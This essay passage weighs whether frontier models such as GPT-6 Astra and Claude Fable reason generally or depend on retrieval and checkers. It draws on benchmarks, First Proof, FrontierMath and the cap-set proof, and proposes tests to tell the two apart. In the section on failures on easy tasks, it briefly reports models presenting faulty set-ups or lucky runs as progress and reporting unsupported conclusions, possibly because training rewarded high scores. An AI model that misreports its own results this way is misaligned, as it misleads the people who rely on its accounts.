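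Scores for separate fields are more informative. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 points in mathematics and 164 in software, while Claude Fable 5.1 has 167 in software. If the points mean the same in both fields, the six-point gap between Astra's scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate. Leading models have different strengths, but on these benchmarks their abilities in the two fields are not years of progress apart.

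A wider comparison shows a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including biology, finance, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan and colleagues call it "bad at software engineering". If one general ability explained nearly all of a model's performance, the overall leader should rarely do badly in a whole field, especially one with so many automatic checkers.

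Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with a single common ability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on the index, but Fable 5.2 scores 17 points higher on the staff tasks. The index barely reflects whatever gave Fable 5.2 that advantage. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks often favour work that is easy to grade, so the index may largely measure ability at that sort of work. The comparison covers only two models and one small organization's tasks, though, so the difference could partly reflect how well each model happens to suit Epoch AI's preferences.

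### Failures on easy tasks

The same model can be superb at one task and mediocre at an apparently easier one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model can use a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6%. The researcher Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports. Sceptics can turn this unevenness into an argument:

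1. A system that could reason in general would manage easy tasks as well as hard ones.
2. Models that prove famous theorems fail at tasks an office worker finds easy.
3. They therefore can't reason in general.

The first premise is too strong, because it would imply that people lack general reasoning ability too. Neuroskeptic, a neuroscientist, has no mathematics qualifications past high school, but nobody would conclude from this that Neuroskeptic can't reason. Many excellent mathematicians would be bad at diagnosing a patient or drafting a contract. Expertise is narrow because it requires knowledge that takes people years to acquire, and general reasoning doesn't supply that knowledge by itself.

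The comparison with human experts is imperfect, though. A mathematician who can't diagnose a patient has usually never studied medicine, while a language model has read a great deal about nearly every field. Models also make elementary mistakes close to their strongest subjects, as when GPT-6 Astra misread its own pilot experiment on language models. Many human experts are careless, but they rarely have gaps like that at the center of their own specialism.

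Whether a failure is evidence of poor reasoning depends on its cause. To use a computer, a model must read the screen and click in the right place, and it can fail at either even when it has a clear plan. OpenAI's o3 had a similar problem with visual puzzles, where it often produced the right rule but not the right grid. Occasional slips in a long task, like those in the Tower of Hanoi, are mainly a reliability problem and can happen even when the method is sound.

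Mistaking a faulty set-up for a discovery, or lucky training runs for progress, counts more heavily against a general reasoning ability. In these cases the models had the relevant information but drew the wrong conclusion from it, or reported a conclusion that it didn't support. Reaching sound conclusions from evidence is a large part of what people mean by reasoning. However, some of the misleading reports may have come from training that rewards high scores rather than from an inability to see the problem.

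People can also overcome their weaknesses by practising. A neuroscientist who never studied calculus, for example, could take a course in it. This ability matters most to those who, like François Chollet, stress how efficiently a system learns. Epoch AI tests whether models improve with practice using *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated board game that a model plays eight times for practice and twice for a score. The original analysis was titled *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice*. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median human on average, and occasionally as well as top players. But a model could reach such a score by playing well from the start, so the scores don't show whether it learned anything from its practice games.

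## Which observations would tell the explanations apart

Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that AI's failures in mathematics usually go unannounced, and that reports often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing used.

A test can separate two explanations only if its result would be more likely under one than the other. The predictions also have to be made before the result is known, because people can usually reconcile a known result with either explanation.

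Suppose a model with the proof checker Lean would solve about six in ten problems, whether it has general reasoning ability or a skill that depends on the checker. Its score with Lean then wouldn't favour either explanation. Without Lean, suppose a general reasoner would still solve half of the problems, but a checker-dependent system only a tenth. If the problems are equally hard and unrelated, solving five out of ten without Lean would favour general reasoning by about 165 to 1.

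Even that result wouldn't rule out every narrower explanation. A model could do well without Lean because its training data contained similar proofs, or because its ability is limited to mathematics.

### First Proof

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof in February 2026 with ten questions from their own research. They had proved each answer in about five pages or less but hadn't published the proofs. According to *First Proof*, most of the questions were lemmas, or intermediate steps, from larger works. The team posted encrypted answers and gave the public about a week to try the questions before releasing the key. Models were therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in training, and no company could pick problems that suited its model.

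That round produced no reliable scores, because the organizers didn't grade the answers or enforce any rules. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt at all ten questions with an internal model. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company said at least five of its proofs were probably correct but one it had been confident about was wrong. Its researchers had sometimes prompted the model while it worked, which The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* calls "rule-breaking". Other entries seem to have come from weeklong conversations between people and models. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* adds that some solutions were nearly impossible to check.

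For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran the systems themselves. Four systems each had one attempt at ten new problems, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Abouzaid and colleagues report that seven problems received at least one solution that needed no more than minor revisions. No system made substantial progress on one of the problems, in metric geometry. The problems were meant to be hard for AI, and several slightly weaker models had failed at all ten in half-hour trials.

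The third batch followed in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. A wrong answer could now lose points, so submitting nothing could be better than submitting a doubtful answer. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models each system used.

| System | Main models | Problems solved, out of 10 |
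|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean, an academic harness | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two fewer problems in June than in October. Each October problem was solved by at least one system. Siege submitted only five answers, and two of those still fell short. GPT-6 Astra did better inside ProofCouncil than on its own but worse inside MerLean, so a harness can lower a model's performance as well as raise it.

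These scores are strong evidence against lookup, since the answers weren't public. They are weaker evidence against approximate retrieval, because a similar proof may have been public. They don't show whether the models have general reasoning ability or are good only at mathematics, since we would expect the same scores in either case.

The open-weight system's zero is some evidence about breadth. Epoch AI had found that open-weight models were about four months behind the leaders on general benchmarks. But the reviewers judged Humanize generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which puts it about ten months behind. If a single ability explained both kinds of score, the two gaps should have been similar.

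First Proof also asks each contributor to describe the solution's main idea and difficulty before the test. For a June problem about weighted sums of random yes-or-no outcomes, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov wrote that the solution depends mainly on spotting a connection with a conjecture almost 40 years old, which takes wide knowledge of the literature. ProofCouncil missed the connection but proved several cases by another route, and the referees considered some of this work new. This could be evidence against retrieval, since a system that relied on the literature should have found the connection. One could also argue that retrieval works by resemblance and that the conjecture doesn't look much like the problem. Nobody had written down beforehand what result to expect if the system relied on retrieval, so this result can't show whether it did.

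### FrontierMath: Open Problems

First Proof's problems already have solutions, but nobody had solved the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems when Epoch AI added them. The set included 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Each requires an answer that a program can check, such as a mathematical object with certain properties. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that one aim is to provide a "denominator" for AI's successes, meaning a chosen set of significant problems out of which to count them.

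An editorial board sorts the problems into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", before anyone solves them. This makes it harder to play down a problem's importance afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, the first problem AI solved was a moderately interesting conjecture about hypergraphs, a kind of network, and its proposer, Will Brian, planned to write up the solution for publication. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem because "in hindsight" it wasn't notable enough. It had removed another problem in March for a similar reason, also after AI produced a solution. Epoch AI may have been right both times, but removing problems after AI solves them will make the list understate what AI can do.

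Two famous problems on the list were solved in August, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Epoch AI provisionally marked this as solved by AI, though the credit went to three people and Claude. The other was to find a polynomial whose roots have a pattern of symmetries called the Mathieu group M₂₃. Epoch AI marked this as solved by humans, because one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate their reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and suggested counting them as AI solutions when a study needs a yes-or-no answer.

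Epoch AI doesn't publish percentage scores for individual models on this list, because it retires problems once somebody solves them. In June it also stopped displaying failed attempts, which makes it harder to see how often AI has failed on a problem. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems may have no solution that its programs could accept, so even a perfect reasoner wouldn't score 100%.

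Problems on the list need a program that can check answers, and Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may turn out to be especially well suited to problems of this kind. Solving them would be good evidence against retrieval, but it would not distinguish general reasoning from a skill that depends on having a checker, because we would expect success from either.

### A proof as surprising as the cap-set solution

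Timothy Gowers's standard, a proof that surprises him as much as the 2016 cap-set solution did, depends on the quality of one result.

The card game SET is a small version of the cap-set problem. Each of its 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, with three options for each. Three cards form a "set" if every feature is the same on all three or different on all three. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such trio, and the largest has 20 cards. Mathematicians wanted to know how large a cap set could be in a deck of 3ⁿ cards with *n* features each.

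For decades, the best upper bounds were only slightly better than 3ⁿ/*n*. In May 2016, Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach found a new method for a related problem. Within weeks, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt independently adapted it to show that a cap set has at most about 2.756ⁿ cards. With 1,000 features, the old bounds allowed a cap set to contain roughly one card in a thousand, while the new bound allows fewer than one in 10³⁶.

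The proof takes only a few pages. In a version due to Terence Tao, it goes roughly like this:

1. Number the options for each feature 0, 1 and 2. Three different cards form a set exactly when the numbers for every feature add up to a multiple of three.
2. Write a polynomial in the three cards' numbers that equals 1 when this happens and 0 otherwise, counting only remainders after division by three. Within a cap set, it equals 1 only when all three cards are the same card.
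3. Break the polynomial into simple pieces, each of which is a function of one card multiplied by a function of the other two. Linear algebra shows that this takes at least as many pieces as the cap set has cards.
4. The polynomial has degree 2*n*, so in each of its terms, at least one card contributes a degree of no more than 2*n*/3. Few expressions have such a low degree, so a small number of pieces is enough. The cap set must therefore be small too.

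The cap-set proof shows why Gowers's standard is hard to apply after the fact. A student who has taken linear algebra can follow every step, and mathematicians had used polynomials on similar problems before. By a strict enough standard, even this proof recombines known techniques. People were surprised that such simple tools worked so well on a problem experts had failed to solve for years, but that surprise fades once everyone knows the proof. It also varies from person to person, and someone who had been thinking about polynomials in early 2016 might have been less surprised than Gowers.

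Researchers could make the standard fairer by asking several experts to write down, before a model starts, which methods they would try and how strong a result they expect. If the model then used a method on nobody's list and proved a much stronger result than they expected, no one could later claim that the experts had predicted it. A sceptic might still find the method in an obscure paper, but would have to explain why none of the experts had listed it.

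### Six further tests

The table lists six other tests. The narrower explanation varies by row, because a test that provides good evidence about retrieval may provide little evidence about checkers.

| Test | If the model reasons generally | If the narrower explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Take away the checker | It does somewhat worse | It rarely succeeds |
| Publish every attempt, including failures | Success depends mainly on how hard the problem is | Success depends mainly on closeness to published work |
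| Train a model only on material from before a known discovery | It sometimes makes the discovery or finds another route | It gets no further than close variations on older work |
| Set problems in a newly invented formal system or programming language | It learns the rules from a manual and soon does nearly as well as in a familiar one | It does far worse, even with the manual |
| Try the same model in many fields without retraining | It does well even in fields nobody trained it for | It does well only where developers gave it a lot of checkable practice |
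| Alter problems that people have already solved | It notices which steps no longer work | It repeats the old solution whether or not it still works |

Some experiments already resemble **taking away the checker**. In Anthropic's logic-bug experiment, the best model found 15 of 21 bugs without any signal that it was getting closer. In First Proof, GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs for human referees and got seven out of ten right. Neither experiment measures how much a checker helps, because neither had the same model try the same problems with and without one. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) compares two agents on open problems, but both used Lean to check their proofs.

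A fair comparison of how a model does with and without Lean would have to allow for the extra work Lean creates. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. A model might therefore do better without Lean simply because it has less to write. If it did well without Lean, a sceptic could reply that it had already benefited from checkers during training, and that removing the checker for the test can't undo that benefit.

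Epoch AI has come closest to **publishing every attempt**, with a separate benchmark of 68 difficult Erdős problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run, which allowed one attempt at each problem and a budget of $300. Four other models solved none. Astra solved three more with larger budgets and repeated attempts, and the computing for all its attempts cost over $220,000.

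The repeated attempts show that luck explains little of Astra's results. Astra solved one problem on all six tries, another on all four, and three more on only some tries. It failed all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and the odds of six successes in a row would be one in seven million. Astra's success should depend on how hard a problem is if it uses general reasoning, and on how close the problem is to published work if it uses retrieval, so mathematicians would need to compare the problems on both measures.

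By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. A proponent can therefore argue that the low scores in September reflected a small budget and the added work of writing proofs in Lean, rather than a lack of ability.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI models on 200 conjectures picked at random from recent papers, instead of on famous problems. They made up to three attempts at each conjecture, using a stronger model each time, at a cost of a few dollars or less per conjecture. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Another copy of the same model accepted 84% of these, but no experts checked them. Even if many of the solutions turn out to be wrong, the success rate is far higher than on the Erdős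 problems.

Much of this success fits the narrower explanation. Jenne and colleagues had a model classify the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts. It judged about 60% to be standard examples that any specialist would try, and the rest to be routine variations. Some counterexamples exploited careless wording, such as a network with only one point, which the conjecture's author had probably meant to exclude. The few from the third attempt were typically less routine. A proponent of the general-reasoning explanation can reply that many conjectures in ordinary papers are easy, so solving them by easy methods doesn't show that a model lacks better ones.

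The cap-set problem would be a good choice for a test of **training only on earlier material**. A developer could train a model on text from before May 2016 and ask it for a better upper bound. This would be expensive, and the developer would have to remove every later document, including new editions of old ones. Gowers's idea of testing weaker models that have seen less of the literature is similar but cheaper.

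Researchers have run approximations of this test. The latest published training cutoff of any model that Epoch AI had tried on the Erdős problems by October was June 2026, before anyone had solved them, so Astra can't have remembered the solutions. In Epoch AI's training-method experiment, neither model had seen the human invention it was trying to match either, and neither came close to matching it. A sceptic could still discount a successful rediscovery, because new ideas often appear when their ingredients are already in print. If the model failed, a proponent could say that a model trained on less text is weaker, so its failure is weak evidence about current models.

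**An invented language** avoids some of these difficulties, because researchers can create one after a model's training ends. They could write a manual for the language, translate a set of programming problems into it, and give the model similar problems in Python for comparison. They would mainly look at how far the model's score drops in the new language and how quickly the drop shrinks with practice. If the model solved 80% of the problems in Python, a score of 70% in the new language would be hard to explain as retrieval of remembered code, whereas a score of 10% would be expected from retrieval.

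The nearest large-scale test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which the best models now score close to 100%. As long as they could run code, models in the experiment by Koplow and colleagues also found randomly generated rules that they can't have memorized. A sceptic can point out that small games and artificial rules are far simpler than a working programming language. It is also hard to invent a language that isn't a disguised version of an old one, so a model that succeeds might only be translating. A proponent could also explain away a failure, because programmers make mistakes with unfamiliar syntax even when they understand the problem.

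Companies routinely test **the same model in many fields**. Besides its near-perfect score in mathematics, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench, according to OpenAI. It did much worse on the work of Epoch AI's staff. This pattern seems to fit the narrower explanation better, although the tests differ in difficulty and in how strictly people grade them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which fields the company trained Astra for, so a sceptic can attribute any success to special training. To prevent this, researchers could choose fields at random after a company has finished training a model, and include some with few practitioners and no automatic checkers. A proponent could still blame poor results in such fields on missing knowledge, so the model should get the same reference books as the people it competes with.

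First Proof has already tried **an altered version of a solved problem**. Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip of paper can form a smooth Möbius band, a loop with a half twist, only if it is more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For the June batch, Schwartz replaced the paper with triangles that the solver has to distort in certain ways. A solver couldn't simply apply the published theorem but could still use the ideas behind its proof.

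Three systems solved the geometry problem by adapting a published proof. Schwartz had written beforehand that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't might need years. Schwartz would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike the original. The fourth system, Princeton's Momus, applied the old theorem directly, even though it doesn't cover distorted triangles. One would expect this mistake from a system that relies on resemblance, but technical faults had also disrupted Momus's run.

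A sceptic can say that the three successes depended on finding a similar proof, as approximate retrieval predicts. A proponent can answer that the systems had to identify which parts of the argument still worked after the change, as Schwartz's graduate student would. One of the systems, ProofCouncil, also surprised the reviewers with an arrangement of six triangles for the second half of the problem. A better test would pair two changes that look equally small, one that leaves the old argument working and one that breaks it.
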